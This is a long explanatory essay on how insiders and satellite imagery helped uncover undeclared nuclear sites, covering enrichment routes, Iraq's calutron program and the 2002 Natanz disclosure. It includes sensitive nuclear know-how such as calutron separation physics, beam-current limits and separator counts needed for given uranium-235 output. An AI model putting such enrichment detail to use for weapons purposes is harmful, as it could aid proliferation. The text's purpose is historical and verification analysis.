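# Human sources and overhead imagery in the discovery of undeclared nuclear sites

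## What can an insider or an overhead image show about a hidden nuclear site?

An undeclared nuclear site is a nuclear facility that a state keeps secret from international inspectors, although it is required to report the facility or the inspectors would expect it to. Iraq built several in the 1980s. Iran later built others, and Syria very probably did too. Outsiders have learned about such sites mainly from human sources, meaning people who pass on inside knowledge, and from overhead imagery, meaning pictures from satellites or aircraft, which can show something on the ground that looks out of place.

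How much insiders and overhead images each contribute to the discovery of a hidden site depends heavily on the kind of plant and on which of several events is called "discovery." A popular reading of these cases, which may be right, is that insiders make the discoveries and images mostly confirm them.

### Two routes to weapon material

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a weapon, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Most power reactors use fuel below 5 percent. Specialists call anything above 20 percent highly enriched, and weapon-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Uranium-235 differs only slightly in weight from the far more common uranium-238, so each machine raises the share only a little and a plant has to link many together.

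How big the plant is depends on the machine. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Scott Kemp described K-25, the American plant of the 1940s that pushed uranium gas through porous membranes, a method with the name gaseous diffusion. It covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times the electricity of Detroit, all for about 20 weapons' worth of uranium a year. Roughly 2,500 gas centrifuges, which are tubes spinning at very high speed in a vacuum, have the same capacity. They fit in a hall the size of a high school gymnasium and draw about as much power as an office building of that size. (Iraq bet on yet another method, electromagnetic separation in large magnet machines called calutrons.)

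The plutonium route needs a reactor, which irradiates uranium fuel and turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant, which extracts the plutonium chemically. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put the cost of even a small reactor and a primitive reprocessing plant, with the industry to support them, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

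A reactor must shed heat continuously or its fuel melts, a problem that centrifuges mostly don't have. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) describes how satellites can detect this cooling. Many production reactors have large cooling towers several tens of meters high, and a satellite with one-meter resolution can detect both the tower and the vapor plume at its top. Reactors that use river or lake water instead leave a warm patch that thermal sensors can detect. Because the fuel needs at least several weeks of irradiation, a satellite that returns every few days has many chances to observe the reactor running.

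A centrifuge plant offers much less to detect. In a 2008 Physics Today article, Kemp and his co-authors put its power use at about 160 watts per square meter, comparable to a food-service building, against 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and nobody could detect the traces from more than a few kilometers away. They concluded that finding a covert plant is impractical unless one already knows where it is.

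This is probably the best physical argument for relying on insiders, but it needs two qualifications. The article's claim that infrared imaging cannot detect such plants seems too strong. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, described a coarse thermal image of the North Korean centrifuge plant at Yongbyon in which the whole plant appeared warmer than its surroundings, with a hot spot that led analysts to two banks of small cooling units. However, those analysts already knew the building was a centrifuge plant. More importantly, the argument concerns a plant already in operation. Lewis, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, points out that builders can disguise finished vents and electrical substations but have a hard time hiding the construction work.

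### What inspectors checked before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Until 1991 it did this largely by checking each state's declared material at its declared sites, and it did not search whole countries.

Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalled that what the IAEA knew about Iraq came only from two visits a year to the Tuwaitha research center. Inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site.

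*INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a study of the model agreement behind these inspections, argued that the agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. It was replying to former inspectors who had said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq declared. The limit on inspections therefore came more from practice than from law. Davis and Kay, two members of the 1991 inspection teams, added in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the agency had never used its authority to demand special inspections, and that its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. The agency also had no satellite imagery unit of its own until 2001, according to Pabian. Before 1991, national intelligence services were therefore almost the only bodies looking for undeclared sites, and they had no regular way to pass leads to inspectors.

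### Five stages of discovery

It helps to split "discovery" into five events:

1. Suspicion: someone outside has reason to think that a secret program exists, somewhere.
2. Location: someone outside knows that a particular place deserves attention.
3. Identification: someone outside knows what the place is for.
4. Proof: there is evidence that convinces parties who do not trust the accuser, such as uranium particles that inspectors collect themselves.
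5. Public disclosure: the rest of the world hears about it.

In an invented case, customs officers in a port become suspicious when a trading company from a country with no chip industry orders several hundred high-grade vacuum pumps. A year later, an image analyst studying pictures of the country's deserts flags a very large pit with a new road leading to it. She has located the site but wrongly guesses that it is a missile depot. Then an electrician who wired the building leaves the country and describes rows of tall spinning tubes, which settles what the site is. An exile group, meaning a political opposition based abroad, hears of the place from a cousin of one of the guards and holds a press conference. Six months later, inspectors wipe a door frame and a laboratory finds enriched uranium in the dust.

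The newspapers will credit the exile group with discovering the plant, although it came fourth. The customs officers, the analyst, the electrician and the inspectors were each the first to contribute some part of the discovery.

Suppose instead that the electrician left earlier and named the desert valley, and the analyst looked there because of him. His report is then what intelligence people would call a cue, information that analysts use to choose which area to search or which building to examine. In this version the insider supplied both the location and the identification, and the picture only confirmed them. But the public would see the same thing in both versions, a press conference followed by a satellite photograph.

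The Physics Today article dates the first revelation of Iran's centrifuge program to August 2002 and credits non-government sources. Kemp said in his lecture that the United States found out around 1991 because it was watching people involved in the Iranian and Pakistani programs. The earlier date refers to suspicion and the later one to public disclosure, and neither date shows who first singled out a particular building.

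### What a picture shows, and what it leaves out

Image analysts work from a handful of features. Pabian's list includes size, shape, shadows, surroundings and change over time, as well as what he calls signatures, the features a type of plant needs to function. For example, coal-fired and nuclear power stations both have generator halls, switchyards and large cooling systems, but only the coal plant has a black heap of fuel beside a conveyor. At a suspected nuclear site, useful signs include excavation, heavy power lines, water pipes, ventilation, fences and traffic.

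Lewis notes that firms now sell satellite images in which each pixel covers 35 centimeters, about the width of a hubcap. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) argue that further sharpness no longer matters much, and that the more important change is how often satellites return, which can be several times a day. With frequent images, an analyst can see when digging started, or watch a hall go up before the roof hides the inside.

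A roof limits what overhead images can show of a building's interior. The enrichment plant at Yongbyon is a useful example because outsiders have studied it for years and know roughly what it contains. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) used overhead images to measure the first centrifuge hall at 120 by 15 meters. Images taken during construction of the second hall in 2013 showed its concrete floor in three sections, the main one 93 meters long. From this the paper estimated that the second hall might hold six cascades of 330 centrifuges. But the figure of roughly 2,000 centrifuges in the first hall came from North Korean hosts, who gave it to a visiting Stanford University team in 2010. The images also showed nothing of the layout of a workshop that builders renovated under an existing roof.

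Telling whether the plant was running is harder still. Stains spreading on the roofs near the cooling units show that the air conditioning worked, but operators would want it on whether or not the centrifuges were spinning. Snow melting above the stations that feed uranium gas into the centrifuges is better evidence, since those stations need heat only while the plant runs. But a plant at full capacity should have moved 300 to 400 gas cylinders after 2012, and 38 North saw no such transfers. Even this careful work on a known enrichment plant left a range of possibilities. When more buildings went up nearby in 2023, 38 North could not tell what most of them were for (*Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center*, 2023).

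Inactivity is sometimes easier to infer from satellite images than intent. After American strikes on Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, Rodgers saw that nobody had replaced the wrecked transformers at Natanz or cleared the debris from the roads at Isfahan, and concluded in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that work there had stopped. When Iran later put new roofs over damaged buildings, The Jerusalem Post reported that analysts did not know what was happening beneath them. One analyst thought the roofs might hide the recovery of surviving equipment, or might only mean that Iran considered the structures worth keeping.

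Overhead images can also mislead analysts. Pabian gives the example of a round concrete foundation near Shiraz, Iran, which looked like the early stages of a reactor but turned out to be for a 30-story hotel. He also warns that people on the ground may try to deceive analysts, for example by burying power cables or putting a false front on a building. He therefore wants analysts to qualify their conclusions with words like "suspect", "possible" or "probable", though press reports tend to omit them.

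### What an insider knows

An insider can report what overhead images can't show, including what machines are inside a building, what the managers plan to do with the product, and when they hope to finish. An insider can also know about a site before work begins there, when there is nothing to photograph.

But people know only what their jobs let them see. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union and worked out how to make a reliable bearing. According to the Physics Today article, American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he was eventually persuaded to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. Pabian quotes an assessment that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced material for weapons. Zhang and von Hippel's list of Russian enrichment sites shows centrifuges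 gradually replacing diffusion machinery at all four of them. The United States therefore had pictures of the sites and a man who had helped to develop the machine, yet Kemp says that it did not officially conclude that the Soviets were using centrifuges until 34 years after their first centrifuge plant. Zippe could describe the centrifuge he had worked on, but not what Soviet engineers built after he left. Some analysts suspected a switch to centrifuges, but their colleagues didn't believe them.

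The number of possible insiders also varies widely. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq's program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. At the other extreme, Kemp cites Australia, which developed a working centrifuge in about six years with never more than six people on the project. A full plant needs more staff than a laboratory, but a small program gives an intelligence service fewer people to approach.

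Human sources can also mislead by exaggerating their own importance, presenting gossip as something they saw, or lying for money, asylum or political advantage. How much to worry about each depends on how the information got out.

Volunteers, such as defectors and whistleblowers, choose what to tell and often have something to gain from telling it. Once they have left the country, they can't go back to check a detail. A recruited agent is still in place, so a handler can send him back with questions and compare his answers over time. But outsiders rarely learn that he exists, so his part in a discovery is very hard to verify.

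A thief can take documents and photographs from inside a program without an insider's help. They are more credible because people in the program made them for colleagues, not to persuade a foreign government. But they can be forged, and they are usually incomplete. After Israel took part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse, the Washington think tank FDD (2019) urged that Tehran give inspectors the documents Israel had failed to extract.

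Exile groups are the hardest sources to assess. A group may have its own contacts at home or may be publishing material that a government gave it, so a true claim does not show that the group found the information itself. In either case, the group has a political interest in the result.

The four main cases differ in what is publicly known about the role of human sources. The Iraqi case involved a defector. An exile group made the public announcement about Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant. Photographs from inside the building at Al Kibar, in Syria, were central to that case. Governments have said little about their human sources on Fordow, Iran's other underground enrichment plant.

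### Two versions of the claim

"Images mostly confirm what insiders reveal" can mean two things. The strong version is that without insiders, nobody outside would have known which valley or building to look at. A single case in which analysts found the right place without an insider's cue would count against this version, and several would refute it as a general rule.

In the weak version, insiders identify what a building is for. Analysts may have had the building in their files for years, perhaps under the wrong label, but needed a person or a document from inside to learn its purpose. A case would count against this version if analysts correctly identified the purpose from imagery, possibly with help from trade records or intercepted messages, before any insider told them.

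On the physics alone, both versions should do better for centrifuge plants than for reactors, because a reactor has to release its heat somewhere. The historical test is less clear, because the public record probably understates what insiders contributed. Governments can publish a photograph without endangering anyone, but naming an agent may get him killed. Anyone outside an intelligence service can usually establish only that no insider report is known, not that there was no insider.

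## How did Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program escape notice until 1991?

When the American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait began in January 1991, US target files already listed the two large plants where Iraq meant to enrich uranium for bombs, but the planners did not know what the plants were for. Both were to hold calutrons, electromagnetic machines that American physicists had built for the atomic bomb project in the Second World War and that most experts by then considered obsolete. Iraq admitted to the program only in July 1991, after an engineer had defected and UN inspectors had photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutron parts away.

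### How a calutron separates uranium

The calutron takes its name from the University of California, where Ernest Lawrence invented it in the early 1940s. It sorts uranium atoms by weight. A source inside the machine turns a uranium compound into vapor and knocks an electron off some of the atoms, which makes them ions, atoms with an electric charge. A high voltage, about 35,000 volts in Iraq's machines, shoots the ions into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet, and the magnetic field bends their path into a circle. The radius of the circle is

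r = √(2mV/q) / B,

where m is the mass of the ion, q its charge, V the voltage and B the strength of the field.

All the ions have the same charge and energy, so their paths differ only because of their mass. An ion of uranium-238 is about 1.3 percent heavier than one of uranium-235 and follows a circle about 0.6 percent wider. After half a turn, the two beams reach slightly different places and enter separate pockets in a collector. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) gives the gap between the beams as the radius times the difference in mass, divided by the average mass. For a radius of one meter, that is 100 × 3/238, or 1.26 centimeters.

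One pass through a production calutron can raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, far more than one pass through a centrifuge. A second pass, through smaller calutrons, can raise it above 90 percent.

The drawback is that each separator produces little uranium-235, because ions repel one another and a dense beam spreads until the two isotopes overlap at the collector. This limits each beam to around 100 milliamperes in practice. A full ampere of uranium ions, running continuously for a year, carries about 78 kilograms of uranium, of which only a little over half a kilogram is uranium-235. Erkman and colleagues therefore estimate that making 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year takes at least 1,000 single-beam separators, plus some 300 for the second stage. Operators also have to stop each machine regularly, open the tank and scrub it with acid, because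 about 90 percent of the uranium misses the collectors and ends up on the inside of the machine.

### Why experts had written the method off

At its peak in 1945, the calutron plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had more than 1,100 separators in nine buildings and employed nearly 25,000 people. After the war, the US government stopped using calutrons to make weapon material because they were slow and expensive and used enormous amounts of electricity. It then published the technical details in stages up to the mid-1950s. According to Erkman and colleagues, people at the time believed that no country would ever use calutrons to produce enough material for a weapon.

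That belief was still common in 1990. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts had discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient, and most experts thought Iraq was relying on centrifuges. Davis and Kay add that the IAEA and independent experts made the same mistake. Some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had used calutrons even after inspectors had begun to see the evidence.

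Dismissing calutrons made sense for anyone who wanted to generate electricity. The Federation of American Scientists calculates in *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* that enriching uranium for reactor fuel in calutrons takes about five times as much energy as the reactor would get out of it. But a government that wants a bomb or two a year doesn't need its uranium to yield more energy than enrichment uses. In a 1982 report, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had suggested that a country with plenty of cash, spare electricity and a large labor force might find calutrons attractive. Their list of 20 countries that had done research on the method did not include Iraq.

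Iraq nevertheless fitted the description well. It had oil money, and Davis and Kay note that its large hydroelectric capacity lay idle much of the time. It also had a reason to avoid foreign suppliers. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq's leaders decided to depend less on imports, according to FAS. Calutrons suited that policy because they need few sophisticated imports. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had dropped gaseous diffusion partly because they expected the purchases it required to attract attention.

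When Iraq did buy abroad, it disguised the purpose. Its State Electric Establishment ordered iron cores for the magnets from European foundries in a crude shape that would not raise suspicion, and Iraqi plants machined them to their final form. A finished magnet with its coil was about 5.5 meters across and weighed over 50 tons. In 1989, however, US customs officers seized 27 large vacuum pumps bound for Iraq. Experts speculated that the pumps were for enrichment, and in hindsight they were probably for calutrons. The seizure gave reason to suspect Iraq but didn't identify any site.

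Analysts also judged the method by its performance in the 1940s, but Iraqi engineers had added microprocessor controls and fiber optics, which they hoped would keep the machines running more than half the time.

### What Iraq had built by January 1991

Davis and Kay valued the whole nuclear weapons program, of which calutrons were the largest part, at $5 billion to $10 billion. Their estimate of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers comes from Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991, and it is less solid than its frequent repetition suggests. A few weeks earlier, the New York Times had reported that government and private experts estimated 10,000 or more employees. The U.S. Air Force's official study of the air campaign, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), gives a figure of over 20,000, but it also cites Kay, so it doesn't independently confirm his estimate.

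The main plant stood at Tarmiya, on the Tigris about 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. Iraq began installing separators there in January 1990, at roughly one a month. When the bombing began, 8 of the 70 separators planned for the first stage were running and 17 more were being assembled. Davis and Kay put the design output at 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

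The lower end of that range looks realistic and the upper end doubtful. The design called for each ion source to produce 150 milliamperes and run 55 percent of the time. With four sources in each of the 70 separators, Iraq could have made about 14 kilograms a year if nothing was wasted. Even six sources, the most that Erkman and colleagues think would fit in one tank, would give only about 21. To reach 30, Iraq would probably have had to feed the separators uranium already partly enriched by another process. According to FAS, Iraqi chemists were working on such a process for this purpose but had not got beyond the laboratory.

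The machines that existed in January 1991 fell far short of what was planned. In one of them, the ion source currents were approaching 100 milliamperes, and the sources ran only 15 to 25 percent of the time. If all eight machines had performed like that one, Tarmiya would have produced roughly 2 to 3.5 percent of its design output.

Iraq was building a second plant from the same plans at Ash Sharqat, in the north. Published estimates of its distance vary. Davis and Kay put it 500 kilometers from Tarmiya, FAS more than 300 kilometers from Baghdad, and Erkman and colleagues 200 kilometers from Baghdad. The coordinates in a separate FAS list of Iraqi weapons sites put it about 250 kilometers from Baghdad and slightly closer to Tarmiya, so Davis and Kay's figure is much too high.

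### Two hints before the war

The earliest known warning came from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. In spring 1979, according to Erkman and colleagues, an Iraqi engineer visited Klaus Freudenreich, the physicist responsible for a large and unusual magnet there, and wanted to know everything about its construction. The engineer said such a magnet might be useful for storing energy, which made little sense because energy storage would need a superconducting magnet and this one was conventional.

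The engineer also said that Jafar Dhia Jafar had sent him. Jafar had worked with Freudenreich at CERN in the 1970s and later ran Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Freudenreich mentioned the visit to a colleague, Andre Gsponer, who knew how the Americans had arranged their calutrons at Oak Ridge. The CERN magnet had six gaps arranged in a ring, like an orange with every other slice missing, and each gap could have held a separation tank. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium.

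Gsponer left CERN in 1980. By his account, he wrote a paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty describing the danger of electromagnetic separation and naming Iraq. He could not interest anyone in disarmament circles, and he stopped mentioning Iraq in public after experts warned him that doing so could put him and his former colleagues at risk. The full story came out only in 1995, after the calutrons were public knowledge, so hindsight may have made his account more definite. Iraq eventually chose a different magnet. Davis and Kay also date the start of Iraq's calutron work to 1982, after the Osirak bombing, a date Gsponer considers implausible.

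Even taken at face value, the warning named a country and a method but no site. Erkman and colleagues argue that Western governments knew of Iraq's weapons program and made no effective attempt to stop it because it was useful to them. They base this partly on the weak evidence that intelligence agencies could hardly have missed what a few physicists had noticed. The American target list of January 1991 counts against their claim. The United States was going to war partly to destroy Iraq's nuclear program, and would presumably have listed Tarmiya as a nuclear target if it had known what the site was.

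The other hint was physical evidence from Western hostages, whom Iraq held in the months before the war, some of them near nuclear sites, and released in December 1990. The following summer, an American official said that particles taken from these hostages had given evidence of calutron activity. Uranium from a calutron can be distinctive because very little uranium-235 strays into the pocket meant for uranium-238, so the material collected there is extremely depleted. But officials would not say whether the particles had this signature, and nobody treated the finding as conclusive at the time. The account rests on one unnamed official. If it is true, somebody in Washington had a trace of the calutrons weeks before the bombing began, but it did not visibly affect the choice of targets.

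### Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat in the war

On January 16, 1991, the planners' master list contained two nuclear targets, the Tuwaitha research center and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat had entries in the general target files, according to the U.S. Air Force survey, but their role in the nuclear program was unknown. How they got into the files is not public. During the war, analysts came to think that Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory, and the planners added it as a suspected nuclear site.

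Analysts discovered Tarmiya's importance by chance. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit the site's largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance afterwards showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Analysts could see that Iraq valued the equipment highly, even without knowing what it was. They also noticed that Ash Sharqat had identical buildings. Large air raids later destroyed both sites.

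Accounts differ on why Ash Sharqat became a target. Davis and Kay write that the reaction at Tarmiya confirmed that site's importance and led to the raids on both sites. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, aircraft attacked Ash Sharqat as a suspected missile site, and its role in isotope separation became clear only very late in the campaign, or possibly after the war. Both accounts may be right if some analysts saw the resemblance between the two sites while Ash Sharqat was still listed as a missile target. By March 2, two days after the fighting stopped, Ash Sharqat was on a list of nuclear targets to strike if the bombing resumed.

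No insider is known to have described either plant by that date. Analysts had apparently used images to connect Ash Sharqat with the nuclear program, helped by the Iraqi crews' behavior at Tarmiya. This is evidence against the claim that outsiders always need an insider to tell them where to look, although a secret source may have first pointed analysts to the two sites. But no one had learned from the images that the buildings were for calutrons.

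### The engineer and the disks

The first UN inspection team reached Tarmiya in May 1991 and ruled out centrifuges and missiles. Four of the five major buildings had clearly never held any process equipment. The fifth, which the inspectors called building 33, measured about 80 by 120 meters. Two smaller buildings flanked it, with 132 one-megawatt transformers, an extraordinary power supply for a single hall. Other buildings on the site were for chemical processing and had massive air filters suited to trapping fine particles. A calutron plant needs all of this, including chemical processing to recover the large amounts of uranium left in the machines.

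While that team was in the country, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled and told American officials that he had worked on a huge calutron project. The young man had trained abroad and gone home in May 1990 to try to get his family out, but the authorities forced him into the program. He knew many of the calutron sites. According to the New York Times, he also revealed that large parts of the nuclear program had escaped the bombing.

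Davis and Kay write that his testimony made it much easier to piece together the puzzle of Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, which is a more modest claim than that he revealed the sites. The inspectors may well have been able to work it out from the transformers alone, but it isn't clear how far they had got before they heard what he had said.

At least two more Iraqis with detailed knowledge of the program had defected by late September. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that one of them had pointed inspectors to the building in Baghdad, and even the room, where Iraq kept its nuclear records. Davis and Kay, however, describe the building as a long-standing target. Perhaps inspectors already knew about the building and the defector told them which room to search.

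In May and early June, observers watched Iraqi crews bury large round objects near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, then dig them up and move them. They saw more than 20 of these disks on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under tarpaulins. A steel disk more than four meters across could belong to many kinds of heavy machinery, but an analyst who knew about the calutrons could infer that it was probably a magnet pole and worth tracking. The engineer's information may therefore have been most useful as a guide to what to look for, even at sites analysts could already see.

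### Abu Ghraib and Fallujah

On June 23 inspectors went to a military compound at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, to look for this equipment. Guards refused them entry. The team photographed boxes through a fence and heard heavy machinery moving inside. When the Iraqis let them in on June 26, after protests from the UN, the compound was empty.

On June 28 the inspectors, who until then had always given at least six hours' notice, went unannounced to a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Guards again kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they watched a convoy leave by the rear of the compound and drive into the desert. Davis and Kay put it at about 100 trucks, while another account from that summer gives 60 to 80. Other members of the team drove 30 kilometers around the site, caught up with the trucks and photographed them. Iraqi security men fired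 shots, then stopped and searched the photographers, who kept their film. When the UN asked to inspect the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one and let the inspectors spend two days documenting it.

The inspectors now had their own photographs proving that Iraq was hiding a major program. Under heavy pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared three enrichment programs on July 7, of which calutrons were the largest, and claimed that all were civilian. Iraqi staff later gave inspectors drawings and seminars on the machines and helped them recover parts from the desert. The inspectors' photographs seem to have done more to force this admission than anything an overhead image or a defector could show in public. But the inspectors depended on governments for leads, which came from both agents and overhead imagery.

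### Why the images misled analysts

Iraq had taken some care over Tarmiya's appearance. An underground line brought electricity from a major substation several kilometers away, and more underground cables carried it from a substation on the site to the transformer buildings. An analyst looking for heavy power lines would not have found them. Tarmiya also lacked air defenses and rows of fences. Inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, which made fences around the plant less necessary.

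Heat ought to have been the best clue, but only 8 of the 70 separators were working, and probably only part of the time. With all 132 transformers at full load, building 33 would have used nearly 14,000 watts per square meter, more than a gaseous diffusion plant and over 80 times as much as a centrifuge plant. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* pointed out that the heat of a large calutron plant would become visible only once it was producing enriched uranium.

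This explanation is good but incomplete. If power use rose in step with the number of machines, eight separators running together would have drawn about 15 megawatts. An analyst who already suspected the building might well have noticed that, although many ordinary factories use as much. But no analyst was looking for calutrons. The transformer halls that made sense to inspectors in May 1991 had been standing before the war, but to analysts searching overhead images for centrifuges or missiles, they looked like two more buildings on an industrial site.

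American analysts also missed Furat, a site near Baghdad that was making centrifuges, even though centrifuges were what they were looking for. Reuters reported in *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* that allied aircraft had never attacked Furat because planners took it for a general industrial plant, as Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams explained in October 1991. This failure is easier to excuse than the one at Tarmiya because a centrifuge workshop looks much like any other workshop.

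### Two targets and twenty-one sites

A common measure of the intelligence failure compares the two nuclear targets on the January 16 list with the more than 20 nuclear sites that inspectors later found. FAS makes this comparison in its list of Iraqi sites, and the comparison appears to come from the U.S. Air Force survey. The first number comes from the planners' target folder. The second comes from the IAEA's report on its seventh inspection, in October 1991, by which time inspectors had found 21 facilities and described 16 of them as main ones.

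The numbers are sound, but the gap between 2 and 21 mostly reflects failures to identify sites as nuclear. The list of nuclear targets grew to eight during the war, and at its end the Defense Intelligence Agency counted five as destroyed, two as damaged and one as still operational. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were already in the files. Davis and Kay also write that most of the plants that supplied uranium feed and machine parts had been successfully targeted in the war, many of them presumably under some other label. Outside analysts must have missed fewer than 19 sites entirely, though it's hard to say how many fewer.

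### Forty kilograms or half a kilogram

The engineer was right that Iraq had built calutrons, and inspectors confirmed much of what he said about the sites. But American newspapers also reported in June 1991, supposedly on his word, that Iraq had secretly produced 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iraq declared about half a kilogram from Tarmiya, enriched to an average of 4 percent. Davis and Kay put the amount at about 600 grams, which would contain about 24 grams of uranium-235. The newspapers' figure implies well over a thousand times as much uranium-235.

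Iraq had lied to inspectors for months, so its own figure deserved little trust at first. But the 40 kilograms could not have come from Tarmiya. All 70 separators, working as designed, would have needed more than a year to produce that much, and Iraq had installed only 8, the oldest a year before the war. Test machines at Tuwaitha might have added some. In mid-July the inspectors estimated that Iraq could have made at most 3 kilograms, assuming that the calutrons at Tuwaitha had run continuously for at least two years at a very high output. American officials had leaked an estimate of about 12 kilograms, which one of their colleagues called a severe worst case with no evidence behind its assumptions.

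Later inspections supported the low figures. Davis and Kay report that Iraq had obtained material enriched above 10 percent only in amounts of less than a gram at a time, and according to FAS there is no indication that Iraq produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

It is unclear whether the engineer gave the figure of 40 kilograms himself or someone added it before his story reached the press. One American official said the engineer had no first-hand knowledge of how much the machines had produced, and compared him to a car assembly-line worker who fits one part and then announces the car's top speed. The false report was not harmless, though later ones about Iraq's weapons had much graver consequences. It kept appearing in the press through June and July of 1991, while the Pentagon was drawing up a list of new targets to bomb.

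## Did the exile group's 2002 disclosure discover Natanz?

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, probably did not discover Natanz, if discovering a site means being the first outsider to single it out. The group named Natanz at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002, apparently the first time anyone had done so in public. But American analysts had very likely been watching the site for months by then, and they understood its purpose better than the group did. The group did publicize the site, and inspectors visited the plant about six months later.

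### What the group announced

The Council is the political arm of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an armed opposition movement. In 2004 the US State Department listed both as terrorist organizations (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2004). Mojahedin fighters had operated against Iran from Iraq under Saddam Hussein, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *One-on-one with Iran's opposition*.

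The Council's American spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, named two secret sites in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002). One was near Arak, where Iran was building a plant to produce heavy water, which some reactors suited to making plutonium need. The other was Natanz, which he placed on the old Kashan–Natanz highway, across from the village of Deh-Zireh and 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan. He said construction had begun there two years earlier under the cover story of a project to fight the spread of the desert.

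Much of the rest was administrative detail. Jafarzadeh gave the Tehran street address of a front company, Kala-Electric, and the name of its director. He said that the head of Iran's atomic energy organization visited Kashan every month, and that a dispute had broken out with the local governor's office, which had not been told what the project was. Guards had turned away the deputy governor of the province. A contractor, a clerk or a disgruntled local official might have known all this without having seen a centrifuge.

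The published text gives no purpose for Natanz, but reporters evidently got one anyway. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news report from the following day, reports that Council officials called it a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab. The group was still using similar words that December, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) described the site as built to produce nuclear fuel and supply reactors.

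The group's description could loosely fit an enrichment plant, which helps to produce fuel, but specialists took it to mean fuel fabrication, the later step in which a factory turns enriched uranium into reactor fuel. A fabrication plant can't make bomb material. If the group had known about the centrifuges, it would surely have said so, since they were by far the most alarming fact about the site. Later accounts often credit the group with revealing the enrichment plant anyway. The Christian Science Monitor, for example, says the group announced an underground enrichment plant in August 2002.

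The group correctly identified Natanz as a secret nuclear site and knew where it was, but was wrong about the construction schedule. Jafarzadeh expected the buildings to be finished within three months, but the two main halls still lacked complete roofs the following February.

The December text described the structure in more detail, with two halls of nearly 2.5 hectares each, about 8 meters underground and protected by concrete 2.5 meters thick. Analysts who later measured the halls from satellite images got about 3.2 hectares each, so the group's figure was in the right range. The text also claimed that barbed wire protected 100,000 hectares of land. This is presumably a mistake, since that area would equal a square more than 30 kilometers on a side.

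### The evidence that Washington already knew

The best-known case against crediting the group with the discovery comes from arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), he argued that American intelligence watched Iran dig two enormous holes at the site and then told the IAEA. He believed that someone leaked the information to the Council around the same time, and that the Council repeated it and got the details wrong.

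His main evidence is a December 23, 2002 article by Mark Hibbs in the trade publication NuclearFuel. Western officials told Hibbs that analysts at American intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been growing more confident for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The analysts relied partly on high-resolution reconnaissance imagery, supported by information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the article, the United States gave the IAEA limited information, including the exact coordinates of Natanz and Arak. The agency then had a handful of people in Vienna study both sites in commercial satellite photos.

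If this is right, the United States had located Natanz by about the end of 2001, some eight months before the press conference, and already suspected its true purpose. But Hibbs's officials were anonymous, and they had a motive to say they had known all along, because they were speaking after a group of exiles had apparently made a major discovery before the CIA.

The claim about the IAEA has better support. According to Arms Control Wonk, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press that December. He had no obvious reason to protect American intelligence, and the admission invited questions about what his own agency had done since the summer. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) puts the American briefing nearly three months before the press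 conference, which would be in the second half of May. Hibbs's figure points to late June. Either date is early enough for Lewis's argument, and a government that could hand over coordinates in May or June must have identified the site before then.

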